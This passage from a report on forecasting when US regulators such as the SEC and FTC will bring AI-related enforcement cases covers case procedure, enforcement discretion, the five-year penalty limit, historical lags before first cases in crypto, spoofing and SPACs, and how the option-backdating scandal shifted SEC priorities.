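# Forecasting when and how existing regulators will take up AI enforcement

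## How a regulator comes to bring a case

In regulatory enforcement, government agencies investigate suspected breaches of the law and charge the people or companies responsible. American agencies can do this for artificial intelligence (AI) under statutes against fraud, deception and monopoly that long predate the current technology. Those statutes apply whatever technology is involved, so agencies need not wait for Congress to pass new ones. The timing of enforcement depends largely on how a few agencies find, choose and build their cases. It is hard to forecast mainly because most of that work is not public.

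### Who can act, and under what law

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the sale of shares and other investments. The securities laws forbid lying to investors about anything that matters to their decision, and the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids advisers to defraud their clients. These laws cover AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated claims about a product's or company's use of AI, just as they cover invented revenue. The SEC brings only civil cases and refers possible crimes to prosecutors.

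The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and competition. Its main law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair practices as well as unfair methods of competition. The FTC (2025) defines a practice as deceptive if a material claim or omission is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. An AI company that overstates what its chatbot can do risks a deception charge. The FTC could also charge the maker of a harmful chatbot with unfairness, even if the maker never said anything false about it.

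The Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforces the Sherman Act, which forbids cartels and the abuse of monopoly power. The Division and the FTC share the job of blocking mergers that may substantially lessen competition, so either agency could handle a cloud company's purchase of an AI developer.

State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, enforce their states' laws against deceptive business practices and can also sue under federal antitrust law. They often work with the FTC. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee, mentions a case with Colorado against the landlord Greystar over hidden rental fees and one with Maryland against a group of car dealers.

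### From a tip to a judgment

The path to a case is easiest to follow in securities enforcement, because the SEC's staff handbook, the *Enforcement Manual* (2026), is public. A case starts with a lead, such as a complaint from an investor, a referral from a state regulator or stock exchange, a letter from a member of Congress, or a newspaper article. Whistleblowers have a strong reason to come forward, because those who are eligible receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects.

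If the lead looks credible, SEC staff open a "matter under inquiry", a preliminary look with a deliberately low threshold. They generally have sixty days to close it or turn it into an investigation. To decide, they ask whether the facts suggest fraud or other serious misconduct, and whether the losses and the number of investors hurt justify the effort. They also consider whether the SEC has made the subject a priority and whether the practice may be widespread in an industry. Both questions can help a lead about AI at a time when many companies make claims about it. Nathan Marshall, who studied early-stage SEC records with two colleagues, reports in Leeds School of Business' *Who Gets Investigated?* (2026) that tight resources and staff career incentives also affect which leads go forward.

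An SEC investigation begins with requests that the recipient may refuse, and staff need a formal order to issue subpoenas. On March 10, 2025, the SEC moved the power to grant these orders from its enforcement officials, who had held it since 2009, back to the commissioners, the presidential appointees who run the agency. The law firm McGuireWoods expects formal orders to follow current priorities more closely as a result, and investigations may start more slowly. The commissioners' views on AI therefore now matter near the start of a case as well as at the end.

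SEC investigations often last months or years. When staff believe they have a case, they usually send the target a Wells notice, a letter that lists the charges they plan to recommend and invites a reply, normally within four weeks. They then write a memo to the commissioners, who vote in a closed meeting or one after another in writing. If the commissioners approve the case, the SEC either sues in federal court or opens a proceeding before an administrative law judge, a hearing officer inside the agency. Many targets settle without a trial.

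Staff can also drop the matter at any point. The usual sign is a termination letter, which the SEC says does not exonerate anyone.

FTC cases follow much the same steps but use different legal tools. Consumer protection staff compel evidence through a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that can require documents, testimony and written answers. The commissioners may then authorize a complaint if they have "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law. A company that settles signs a consent order, which binds it to terms without an admission of liability. The public has thirty days to comment before the order becomes final.

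The FTC's first deception case against a company under Section 5 may yield little beyond a promise to stop. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency had relied on for most consumer refunds did not authorize them. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, and it can win penalties from a company that violates an existing order or a trade rule. Working with a state can increase the recovery. In the Maryland car-dealer case, the state will administer both the civil penalty and the refunds, and more than $75 million in charges may be eligible for refunds.

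Merger reviews follow a different timetable because the companies start the process themselves. Companies planning a deal above a certain size must notify both the FTC and the Justice Department and wait before closing it. Either agency can lengthen the wait by demanding more documents, a step known as a "second request". A forecaster can therefore often date the window in which the government must decide. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division doesn't need a commission vote to bring a case. Its leadership decides, and the division must then persuade a court.

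### What outsiders see

Most of this process is hidden from the public. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on investigations explains that the agency will not confirm or deny an investigation unless it brings charges. The FTC also usually keeps its investigations private, though it may confirm one that the target has already disclosed, and its commissioners can authorize disclosure when they think it serves the public interest.

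Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues (2020), in *Undisclosed SEC Investigations*, obtained records of every investigation that the SEC closed between 2000 and 2017. According to the Foster School of Business' account of the research, *Undisclosed Investigations*, there were nearly 13,000, and the public initially learned of only 19 percent of them.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the SEC is investigating a certain company, then searches the news and finds nothing. If 19 percent of investigations become public, the forecaster should lower the estimate only to about 26 percent. A lack of news is probably stronger evidence against an investigation when the company is famous, such as a frontier developer (a builder of the most capable general-purpose AI models), because reporters watch it closely and more people are in a position to leak. The 19 percent is an average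 over companies that mostly attract no such attention.

### The freedom not to act

An agency that finds a clear violation may still do nothing, and in most cases nobody can make it act. The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection, a use the agency had never approved. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

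Justice Rehnquist's opinion gave two main reasons for presuming that courts cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. First, the agency has to weigh whether a case fits its policies, whether it would win, and whether its staff would do more good elsewhere, and judges are badly placed to second-guess those judgments. Second, an agency that declines to act is not using its coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, so there is less for a court to protect. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but thought the presumption was at odds with the rule of law. He would have let courts review refusals while giving the agency's reasons considerable deference.

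Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. The Court's example was a labor statute under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue over a tainted union election once an investigation finds probable cause. The Court also left open the case of an agency whose general policy of inaction is so extreme that it abandons its duties. The FTC says only that it *may* bring a case when it has reason to believe that someone has broken the law. So the strength of the evidence against an AI company sets only an upper limit on the chance of a case. Whether the agency brings one also depends on what the people in charge want to do, and they can change their minds or lose their jobs between the time a tip arrives and the vote on a case.

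### The five-year clock

A general federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 2462, limits how long an agency can wait to seek a civil penalty: it must sue within five years of the date when the claim "first accrued". The Supreme Court interpreted that phrase in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013). The SEC alleged that two men at an investment adviser had let a favored client trade in and out of a mutual fund at other investors' expense until August 2002. It sued in April 2008, five years and eight months later, and argued that the clock should start only when it discovered the fraud, or reasonably could have. The Court unanimously rejected that argument. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a defrauded investor may have no reason to suspect anything, but the SEC exists to look for fraud and has subpoenas and paid informants.

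The SEC has five years to seek a penalty, so a false claim about AI that a company made to investors in June 2023 can bring one until June 2028, regardless of when the SEC learns of it. The SEC may ask a target to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline for a set period, and a target that hopes to settle may well agree. Since 2021 the SEC has also had ten years to seek an injunction or an industry bar, and ten years to recover profits from deliberate fraud. A forecaster should expect some cases to arrive close to the five-year limit, long after the claims in them have left the news.

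### Rules, guidance and studies

Enforcement is one of several things a regulator can do about a new practice, and news reports often confuse them. The FTC's recent work on hidden fees shows the difference. The order against Greystar, which required the company to pay more than $24 million and advertise the full rent, came from an enforcement action, a formal case against a named party. The agency's Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees, in effect since May 2025, came from rulemaking and binds every seller of live-event tickets and short-term lodging, including those accused of nothing. In March 2026 the FTC asked the public whether it should write a similar rule for rental housing, but that request does not bind anyone.

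Guidance is weaker than a rule. An agency publishes its reading of the law and prudent companies adjust, but the agency still has to prove a violation of the underlying statute. In a market study, the FTC uses Section 6(b) orders to demand information from companies without accusing them of anything, and it may publish what it learns. A study can lead staff to a case, but it can just as well end with a report and no further action.

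### What "taking up AI" can mean

A prediction that a regulator will "take up AI" could refer to any of six events, which form a rough ladder.

| Rung | What happens | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | An official names AI as a concern or priority | All of it |
| Study | The agency gathers information on a market | Usually the launch, later perhaps a report |
| Investigation | Staff examine possible violations | Often nothing |
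| First case | The agency charges a named party | The complaint or the settlement |
| Case against a large firm | The agency charges a company that can afford a long fight | The complaint, and often rumors beforehand |
| Court judgment | A court decides whether the conduct broke the law | The ruling |

Agencies can skip rungs. The SEC, for example, can bring a first case without any study. A speech may also lead to no further action. The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI developers belongs on the third rung, however much attention it draws.

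A regulator may bring its first case long before it brings one against a large firm. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Of these, 113 were follow-on proceedings, which seek to bar people from the industry after a conviction or an earlier order, and the other 235 were standalone actions. A forecast of the number of SEC actions needs to specify which total it uses. Public companies and their subsidiaries made up a small part of either total. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026* counted five actions against them in the first half of that year, the fewest for any first half in at least 16 years.

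An SEC investigation may not lead to charges quickly, and a case may end without a court ruling, as an invented example shows. Halvery, a listed company, tells investors that its AI reads hospital scans without human help, when in fact contractors read most of them. In January a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that the SEC will investigate Halvery by the end of the year, and a 15 percent chance that, if it does, it will also bring charges by then. The chance of charges within the year is the product, 7.5 percent. The SEC sends a subpoena in May, and Halvery discloses it in August. Anyone who takes the disclosure as a sign of charges by the end of the year is wrong, because the year ends without any. Two years later Halvery settles, paying a penalty and admitting nothing. A prediction that the SEC would eventually bring a case proves correct, but a prediction that a court would rule on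 whether Halvery's claims were fraud proves wrong, because the settlement ended the case without such a ruling.

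## How long first cases take after a new practice appears

Enforcement lag is the time from the spread of a new practice to the first enforcement action about it. Past lags are an obvious starting point for forecasts about AI. If regulators took about two years to bring a first case over earlier new financial practices, a forecast of six months or ten years for a comparable AI practice would need a specific reason.

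The end of the interval is easy to date because it is the day an agency files or announces its first case. Speeches, warnings and market studies do not count. Choosing a start date takes judgment, because years can pass between the invention of a practice and its wide use.

### Four parts of the delay

Before an agency can bring a first case, it has to notice the practice, find a law that covers it, investigate, and decide to charge.

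Regulators can take a long time to notice a problem while customers are happy. Investors in a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, seldom complain until the payments stop. Leeds School of Business reports that the SEC is more likely to investigate companies that do complex or innovative things, and that investigations rise sharply after public events such as a lawsuit or a correction of past accounts. A new practice produces few such events during a boom.

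Regulators can quickly find a law that applies when the misconduct is a lie. They take longer when they must show that something new belongs to an old legal category, as in the long argument over whether digital tokens are securities. Occasionally staff don't have to look for a law because a rule already spells out the duty. For example, brokers and investment advisers had to file Form CRS, a short summary of their services for retail customers, by June 30, 2020. In July 2021 the SEC charged 27 firms that had missed the deadline and counted these cases among its "first-of-their-kind actions" for the fiscal year. Staff could see who had not filed, yet the first cases still came 13 months after the deadline, which is probably close to the minimum for a case that is not an emergency.

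Under the U.S. Code's *Deadline for completing enforcement investigations and compliance examinations and inspections*, SEC staff have 180 days after sending a Wells notice to file a case or tell the enforcement director that they will not, unless the director finds the matter too complex to decide in that time.

The steps often overlap because staff work out the legal theory while they gather evidence, so the durations of the steps can't simply be added to get the total. The only regular statistics cover the time from opening an inquiry to filing.

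### From opening to filing

That stretch averages about two years at the SEC. *Written Testimony of Rebecca L. Sharek* (2023), given to Congress, cites an inspector general's review in which the average fell from 24.1 months in fiscal 2016 to 22.8 months in fiscal 2021, while the share of first cases filed within two years rose only from 53 to 54 percent. Fiscal 2018 was worse. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (2019) gives an average of 25 months for that year, against a target of 20, and reports that staff filed 49 percent of first cases within two years, against a target of 65 percent. The enforcement division stopped reporting on these goals at the agency level in October 2018, so newer numbers appear only now and then.

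The SEC's 24-month average for fiscal 2019 includes emergency cases, in which it can go to court quickly to stop a fraud that is still running. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2019) points out that these cases lower the average, and that investigations of public companies took more than 36 months on average. Blackburne and colleagues also found an average of slightly over three years for listed companies, measured from the opening of an investigation to its closing, whatever the result. Three years is therefore a better guess than two for a listed AI company.

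A forecaster can sometimes estimate when an investigation opened. Few of these investigations were public at the outset, but 44 percent were by the end. Blackburne and colleagues also cite research by David Solomon and Eugene Soltes on fraud investigations from 2002 to 2005, which found that half of the companies that disclosed an investigation did so within about two months of its opening. So when a company announces an SEC investigation, it probably opened fairly recently, and most of the wait is still ahead.

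### Investigations that end without a case

Most investigations produce no charges, though the exact share is uncertain. Blackburne and colleagues could not calculate it because the SEC declined to give them the outcomes. They matched 3,948 investigations to listed companies over a period containing 87,122 company-years (one company observed for one year), or about 4.5 investigations per hundred company-years. Earlier research they cite found enforcement actions in fewer than one company-year in a hundred. Based on these figures, about four in five investigations of listed companies, or more, probably ended without a public case. This estimate is rough because the two counts come from different studies.

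The SEC's numbers are similar. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) reports that the agency closed 1,095 matters without a case in fiscal 2025, the first year for which it disclosed that number. The SEC filed 303 standalone actions that year, so about 78 percent of the matters it finished ended without charges. Counting all 456 actions lowers the share to 71 percent.

Fiscal 2025 was unusual, however. The SEC's statement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a rush of cases before the presidential inauguration and a deliberate change of direction after it. New leaders who clear out their predecessors' cases probably close more matters than usual. The 1,095 may also include preliminary inquiries. Between 1992 and 2010, the SEC closed about 45 percent of those without opening an investigation, according to Blackburne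 and colleagues.

Suppose the SEC has just opened an inquiry into an AI company's claims. If 22 percent of inquiries lead to a case, and 54 percent of those cases arrive within two years, the chance of charges within two years is about 12 percent. The chance should be lower for a listed company, because those investigations take longer, and higher if the inquiry followed a clear public event, since Leeds School of Business reports that such investigations are far more likely to end in charges. A forecaster can infer little from continued silence after two years, because staff complained in the inspector general's survey that investigations stay open after it is apparent that no case will follow.

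### Where to start the clock

The SEC's first Bitcoin case shows how much the measured time to a first case depends on the starting date. On July 23, 2013, the agency sued Trendon Shavers, the Texas operator of Bitcoin Savings and Trust, which it alleged was a Ponzi scheme. Shavers had promised investors up to 7 percent interest a week and taken in at least 700,000 bitcoins, worth more than $4.5 million at the average prices of the time.

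The suit against Shavers came 54 months after Bitcoin's launch in January 2009 and 25 months after its first price boom in June 2011. Shavers began taking money around September 2011, 22 months before the suit, and his scheme collapsed in August 2012, 11 months before it.

Measuring from the launch date exaggerates the delay, because hardly anyone used Bitcoin in 2009 and there was little to police, while measuring from the collapse understates it, because the money had already gone. Enforcement lag is defined as starting when the practice spread, so 25 months is the best of these figures, though a price boom is only a rough marker of spread. The longest figure is five times the shortest, so someone could make regulators look slow or fast by choosing the start date, without reporting anything false.

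### Crypto offerings

*SEC v. Shavers* required little new law. Shavers argued that bitcoins were not money, so his investors had made no investment of money. A federal magistrate judge in Texas rejected the argument within weeks. The SEC did not follow with a wave of similar cases. In June 2014 it settled with Erik Voorhees, who had sold shares in two online ventures for bitcoins without registering them, and in December 2015 it sued the founder of a Bitcoin-mining company over another alleged Ponzi scheme.

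Coin offerings raised a harder legal problem. In these offerings, a company or a group of programmers sells new digital tokens to the public to finance a project. Mastercoin held one in the summer of 2013, and the Ethereum network followed in 2014. The practice became big in May 2016, when The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum software, raised digital currency worth about $150 million. Token buyers were to vote on which projects the fund would finance and receive a share of the returns. In June an attacker drained about a third of the money.

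SEC staff then had to decide whether the tokens were securities. Under the test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case about orange groves, a deal is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others. The token holders' votes complicated the last condition, because investors who run a business themselves do not rely on anyone else's efforts. The SEC concluded that the votes gave holders little real control, since the founders and the people they had picked to screen proposals did the essential work.

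The agency published this reasoning on July 25, 2017, about 14 months after the sale ended, and charged nobody. The securities laws let the SEC issue a report on an investigation instead of bringing a case, and the DAO report served as a warning to others. The report does not count as a first case, but it settled the agency's legal theory.

The first case came 66 days later, on September 29, 2017, when the SEC charged Maksim Zaslavskiy and two companies with fraud over tokens supposedly backed by real estate and diamonds. The SEC alleged that neither company had any real operations. Zaslavskiy had started selling only that summer and had raised at least $300,000. A second fraud case followed on December 1.

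On December 11, 2017, the SEC brought its first coin-offering case that alleged no fraud, against Munchee, the maker of a restaurant-review app. Munchee had been selling unregistered tokens to raise about $15 million. After SEC staff contacted it, the company stopped the sale, returned the money and paid no penalty. In November 2018, Airfox and Paragon became the first companies to pay penalties solely for failing to register a coin offering, at $250,000 each.

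Cases against bigger names took much longer. The SEC sued the messaging company Kik in June 2019 and Telegram that October. It sued Ripple in December 2020 over sales of the token XRP that had begun in 2013. Skadden's *What 2021 Enforcement Results Say About SEC's Agenda* (2021) describes Ripple as a non-fraud case that depended on whether XRP was a security. Skadden also saw the agency turning toward trading platforms, starting with a case against the exchange Poloniex. The SEC did not sue Coinbase, which had opened in 2012, until June 2023.

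Between February and May 2025, after a change of leadership, the SEC dropped seven crypto cases, including those against Coinbase and Binance. It now regards the registration cases as based on a misreading of the securities laws. Someone who correctly forecast that the SEC would sue Coinbase by the end of 2023 would have had much less reason to be confident that the suit would change how Coinbase did business.

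### Spoofing and high-speed trading

A spoofer places a large order, intending to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. Other traders see the order, think the price is about to move and react, and the spoofer profits from their reaction. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 banned spoofing by name in the futures and other derivatives markets overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), so the agency did not have to find its own legal theory against the practice. The ban took effect in July 2011.

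On July 22, 2013, the CFTC brought its first case under the ban, against Panther Energy Trading and its owner, Michael Coscia. Between August and October 2011, they had used a computer program to place orders and cancel them within fractions of a second. They paid $2.8 million. The case came two years after the ban took effect and 21 months after the trading stopped, even with a statute written for the purpose.

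The start of the wave of spoofing cases is harder to date than the first case. The CFTC brought several cases in 2015, including one against Navinder Sarao, a British trader whom it accused of contributing to the brief stock market crash of May 2010. In January 2018 it filed eight actions on one day, against three banks and six people. The wave began 21 months after the first case if it is dated from the 2015 cases, and 54 months after if it is dated from the 2018 actions.

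The first case took longer in share markets. On October 16, 2014, the SEC charged Athena Capital Research in what it called its first case of manipulation by high-frequency trading. From June to December 2009, Athena's program had made large trades in the last two seconds of the trading day to push closing prices on Nasdaq. The firm paid $1 million without admitting wrongdoing. The SEC brought the case shortly before the five-year limit would have barred penalties for the last of those trades. It had known that high-speed trading was common since at least January 2010, when it wrote in a paper on market structure that estimates typically put such trading at half of all share volume or more. Investigators probably took this long partly because they had to reconstruct intent from enormous numbers of orders.

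### Blank-check companies and the early internet

A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), or blank-check company, sells shares to the public and then looks for a private business to take public through a merger. SPACs boomed in the second half of 2020, after the largest one yet raised $4 billion that July.

On July 13, 2021, the SEC announced charges over the planned merger of Stable Road, a SPAC, with the space company Momentus. The SEC alleged that Momentus had told investors it had successfully tested its engine in space, although its only test there had failed, and that Stable Road had passed on the claim without proper checks. Skadden counted seven months between the conduct and the charges, about a third of the usual length of an investigation. Staff had reason to hurry because shareholders had not yet voted on the merger and a case could still protect them. Two weeks later the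 SEC charged the founder of Nikola, a truck maker that had gone public through a SPAC.

The SEC had already brought a SPAC case in June 2019, over a 2015 merger between a SPAC and Ability, an Israeli surveillance company. If that case counts as the first, the lag is negative, because it came a year before the boom. Stable Road is a better marker of how fast the agency reacted to the boom.

Fraud on the early internet drew a case sooner than almost any other new practice. The SEC brought its first internet cases in 1995, soon after Netscape released its web browser in December 1994. One concerned investments in an eel farm. Staff could move fast because these were familiar kinds of fraud in a new medium. The wave of cases came more than three years after the browser's release, in October 1998, when the SEC filed 23 actions in a single sweep against 44 people and companies. Many of them had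 recommended shares without disclosing that they were paid to do so.

### Nine first cases

The table compares these practices with two others from the SEC's list of first-of-their-kind actions for fiscal 2021. Decentralized finance is lending and trading through blockchain software, without a bank or broker. Regulation Crowdfunding lets small companies sell shares to the public online. Each lag is measured from the date of wide use, and the lag from an earlier starting point is in parentheses.

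| Practice | Earlier starting point | Wide use | First case | Lag in months | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet investment fraud | 1993, first popular web browser | December 1994, Netscape | 1995 | Under 13 (about 24) | October 1998, about 40 months later |
| Bitcoin investment schemes | January 2009, launch | June 2011, first price boom | July 2013 | 25 (54) | None before coin offerings |
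| Spoofing in futures | July 2010, Congress passes the ban | July 2011, ban takes effect | July 2013 | 24 (36) | 2015 or January 2018, 21 or 54 months later |
| High-speed manipulation of shares | June 2009, Athena's trading begins | January 2010, SEC paper | October 2014 | 57 (64) | None clear |
| Fraudulent coin offerings | July 2013, Mastercoin | May 2016, The DAO | September 2017 | 16 (50) | December 2017, 2 months later |
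| Unregistered coin offerings, no fraud alleged | July 2013, Mastercoin | May 2016, The DAO | December 2017 | 19 (53) | November 2018, 11 months later |
| SPAC mergers | 1993, first modern SPAC | July 2020, boom | July 2021 | 12 (over 300) | Within 5 months |
| Decentralized finance | December 2017, first large lending system | June 2020, boom | August 2021 | 14 (44) | None clear |
| Regulation Crowdfunding offerings | May 2016, rules take effect | May 2016, rules take effect | September 2021 | 64 (64) | None clear |

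The median lag from wide use of a practice to the first case is 19 months. Seven of the nine first cases came within about two years, and the other two took around five. The median is 53 months when measured from the earlier dates, nearly three times as long.

The gap between the first case and the wave varies more, from two months to four and a half years, and four of the practices had no clear wave of their own. The internet and coin-offering waves both followed the creation of a specialist team. The SEC set up an Office of Internet Enforcement in July 1998, three months before its sweep, and a Cyber Unit in September 2017, four days before its first coin-offering case. Two examples do not prove much, and an agency may create a unit because it is already preparing cases. The pattern may still matter for AI, which is covered by the SEC's Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, created in February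 2025.

### What a list of first cases leaves out

A list like this makes regulators look faster than they are because it leaves out practices that never drew a case, an error called selection bias. Suppose ten new practices spread in January 2020. Six of them draw a first case, after 12, 24, 36, 48, 60 and 72 months, and the other four never do. Someone listing first cases in 2030 would find six lags, three of them 36 months or shorter, so a new practice would seem to have an even chance of drawing a case within three years. The true chance was three in ten, and it took 60 months for half of the ten practices to draw a case.

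The other error, censoring, comes from counting too early. Suppose the same person makes the list in January 2023. Only the cases at 12, 24 and 36 months have happened, so the average lag is 24 months, although the six lags will eventually average 42. In 2023, the three practices that will draw a case later can't be told apart from the four that never will. Leaving practices without a case off the list discards the information that they have already gone three years without one.

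The remedy is to keep all ten practices and calculate the hazard rate, which is the chance each year that a practice without a case will get its first one. In the example, one of the ten practices draws a case in the first year, one of the remaining nine in the second, and one of the remaining eight in the third. The hazard rates are 10, 11 and 12.5 percent, and they are correct even in January 2023, before anyone knows what will happen to the other seven. The method needs a list of new practices compiled without regard to whether they led to cases. Old warnings from regulators and old conference programs might supply one.

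Both errors affect the nine practices above. Most are on the list because they became famous, partly through an enforcement case. Regulation Crowdfunding, which has the longest lag, comes from the SEC's own catalogue of firsts and would be easy to forget. The list also omits practices that outsiders exposed, such as stock option backdating, which academics and reporters uncovered, and improper mutual fund trading, where New York's attorney general acted first. Censoring matters more for AI than for anything in the table. A practice that spread after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 cannot yet have a lag of much more than four years, so longer lags are still missing from the AI record.

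### One to two years, if a case comes at all

Judging from this record, when a financial practice spreads widely and eventually leads to a case, the first one usually comes one to two years after the spread, though perhaps one in five takes about five years. The SEC brought its first AI washing cases about 16 months after ChatGPT's release, which fits the usual range. A first case is likely to come sooner when the practice involves plain lies, especially if investors can still get out, and later when proof depends on large amounts of data or few people are complaining.

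The range does not give the chance that a new practice will draw a case within two years, because nobody knows how many practices never drew one. If three practices never drew a case for every nine that did, the share with a case within about two years would fall from 78 percent to 58 percent. If the ratio were nine to nine, the share would fall to 39 percent. Both ratios are guesses, and the true ratio could be lower or higher than either.

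The sample is also narrow. Five of the nine first cases date from 2017 to 2021, four concern crypto, and the SEC brought all but one. Fraud and registration cases by a securities regulator are a poor guide to how long a monopoly case takes, because in a monopoly case the agency must prove market power and harm to competition as well as conduct.

The one-to-two-year range also doesn't show how long regulators take to sue the firms that matter most. The first coin-offering defendant had raised a few hundred thousand dollars, while Ripple had been selling XRP for more than seven years when the SEC sued. The range reflects the lag for the easiest targets, so it is a poor basis for predicting the lag for a frontier developer, which is the hardest kind of target.

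## What press coverage and scandal do to priorities

Regulators learn about some violations from the news, and bad publicity can push them to act. A forecaster needs to know which effect is stronger. If coverage mainly informs an agency, its cases should be concentrated where the violations are worst, but if coverage mainly puts pressure on the agency, they should be concentrated where the press coverage is heaviest. Researchers have tested this question most thoroughly on the stock option backdating scandal of 2006, in which federal investigators investigated more than a hundred companies in about a year over a practice at least a decade old.

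### From a professor's paper to the first charges

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. *Should Size Matter When Regulating Firms?* (Anginer, Narayanan and colleagues, 2012) illustrates backdating with an executive who receives options on April 15, when the shares cost $40, but reports a grant date of March 15, when they cost $30. Each option is worth $10 more than the board intended. Backdating is legal if the board approves it and the company discloses it and follows the tax rules, but companies that backdated options tended to hide it.

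Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, noticed that share prices tended to fall before unscheduled option awards to chief executives and rise afterward. *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) found that the part of the movement that came from the market as a whole followed the same pattern. Hardly any executive can predict the whole market, so it was likelier that some companies had picked the dates in hindsight than that executives had honestly timed awards before good news they knew was coming. The paper came out in a journal in May 2005. Lie and another professor later estimated that 29 percent of firms that granted options to top executives between 1996 and 2005 had manipulated at least one grant, and a senator cited that figure in September 2006 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 109-1072*).

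The *Wall Street Journal* began to cover the subject in November 2005. *The Perfect Payday* (Forelle and Bandler, 2006), a front-page article published on March 18, 2006, opened with Jeffrey Rich, the chief executive of Affiliated Computer Services. Rich's annual grant for 2002 was dated the day the shares hit their lowest price in a year. The reporters put the odds that his run of well-timed grants was luck at about one in 300 billion. The newspaper later named other companies and kept a public scorecard of them.

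On July 20, 2006, the SEC and federal prosecutors jointly announced the first option backdating charges in San Francisco, against former executives of Brocade, a maker of data-storage equipment. In August they charged the founder of the software company Comverse, who fled to Namibia. By September, the SEC was investigating more than 75 companies, according to Truth on the Market's *New Paper on Option Backdating* (2006). By April 2007, more than 160 were under federal examination, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Backdating Investigations* (2007).

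Many of the investigations led to no SEC charges. Akin Gump's *Stock Option Backdating*, a law firm's later tally, lists SEC actions against at least 24 companies and 66 individuals. Those 24 companies are about 17 percent of the 140 that SEC Actions' *SEC Enforcement Trends And Priorities, 2008* reports as under investigation at one point, although the SEC also charged executives of some companies that it did not charge themselves. The cases it brought had very different outcomes. In December 2007 the former head of the insurer UnitedHealth agreed to a settlement worth $468 million. The SEC sued the founders of the chipmaker Broadcom in 2008 and dropped the suit in early 2010, after a judge threw out the related criminal cases.

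The investigations began before the front-page article of March 2006, although the first charges came only four months after it. The SEC began questioning one software company, Mercury Interactive, in November 2004, and another, Brocade, corrected its accounts over option grants in January 2005, 18 months before the charges. So the first cases took about as long as SEC cases usually do. After the article, the number of companies under investigation grew quickly.

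### What the SEC gave up

The SEC's staff did not grow to match the extra investigations, so the agency had to do less of its other work. In *Scandal Enforcement at the SEC*, Choi, Wiechman and Pritchard (2013) compared backdating investigations with the agency's other accounting investigations as the scandal went on. They found that the SEC shifted its mix significantly toward backdating and away from other accounting problems.

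The three researchers then compared earlier and later backdating investigations. Later ones were less likely to target individuals or run alongside a criminal investigation, and more likely to end without a penalty or without any case. The researchers also ran an event study, which measures how far a company's share price moves in response to news, and found that investors reacted less and less to news of a backdating investigation. The accounting errors in the backdating investigations also shrank relative to those in the SEC's other accounting cases.

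The SEC's backdating cases grew weaker over time, but this alone does not show that the agency was giving in to the press, because any agency that learns of a hundred violations at once will probably start with the worst. The comparison with other accounting errors is stronger evidence. An agency making the best use of its staff would stop opening backdating cases once the next one mattered less than the case it displaced, and the SEC seems to have continued past that point. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this directly, because nobody can observe the investigations that the SEC never opened.

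A draft of the study reports the same pattern when backdating is compared with all SEC investigations of public companies. Larry Ribstein, a law professor who thought the whole scandal overblown, reproduces the draft's conclusion in *The opportunity costs of the backdating scandal* (2011). He found the study mostly persuasive but doubted the evidence from share prices. In *Illinois Corporate Colloquium* (2011), he argued that investors may have worked out which companies were involved before the SEC acted, and may have decided that backdating didn't matter much. That would explain the shrinking price reactions, but not why the SEC dropped more of the later investigations.

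Some of the later cases may have ended without a penalty because of the five-year limit on seeking one. Since August 2002, companies have had to report option grants within two business days, and the Congressional Research Service's *Stock Options* lists this among the changes that reduced the opportunity to backdate. Much of the misconduct was therefore about five years old by the time the SEC reached it.

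Ribstein also suggested that the SEC missed Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme because it was busy with backdating. The example is weak, because SEC staff did investigate Madoff from 2006 and closed the matter without checking whether the trades were real. *Wearing Out the Watchdog* (Bonsall, Holzman and Miller, 2019) provides better evidence that busy offices pursue fewer new leads. It found that SEC offices with a large backlog were materially less likely to open an investigation after the events that commonly trigger one.

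### Reporters as a source of leads

Reporters sometimes expose accounting fraud before regulators do. *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) examined 263 companies that the SEC accused of accounting violations. In 75 cases (29 percent), the press had raised the problem before the SEC or the company made it public. Some articles contained the reporters' own analysis, and others repeated allegations from lawsuits, analysts or auditors. Share prices reacted only to the original analysis.

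In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17 percent, reporters 13 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

Both studies start from frauds that came to light, so neither can show how many the press missed. Miller also found that reporters favored companies that interest many readers and stories that are cheap to investigate. An agency that takes its leads from the news will tend to look at well-known companies, even if it isn't trying to please anyone.

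### Did the SEC pick the worst offenders?

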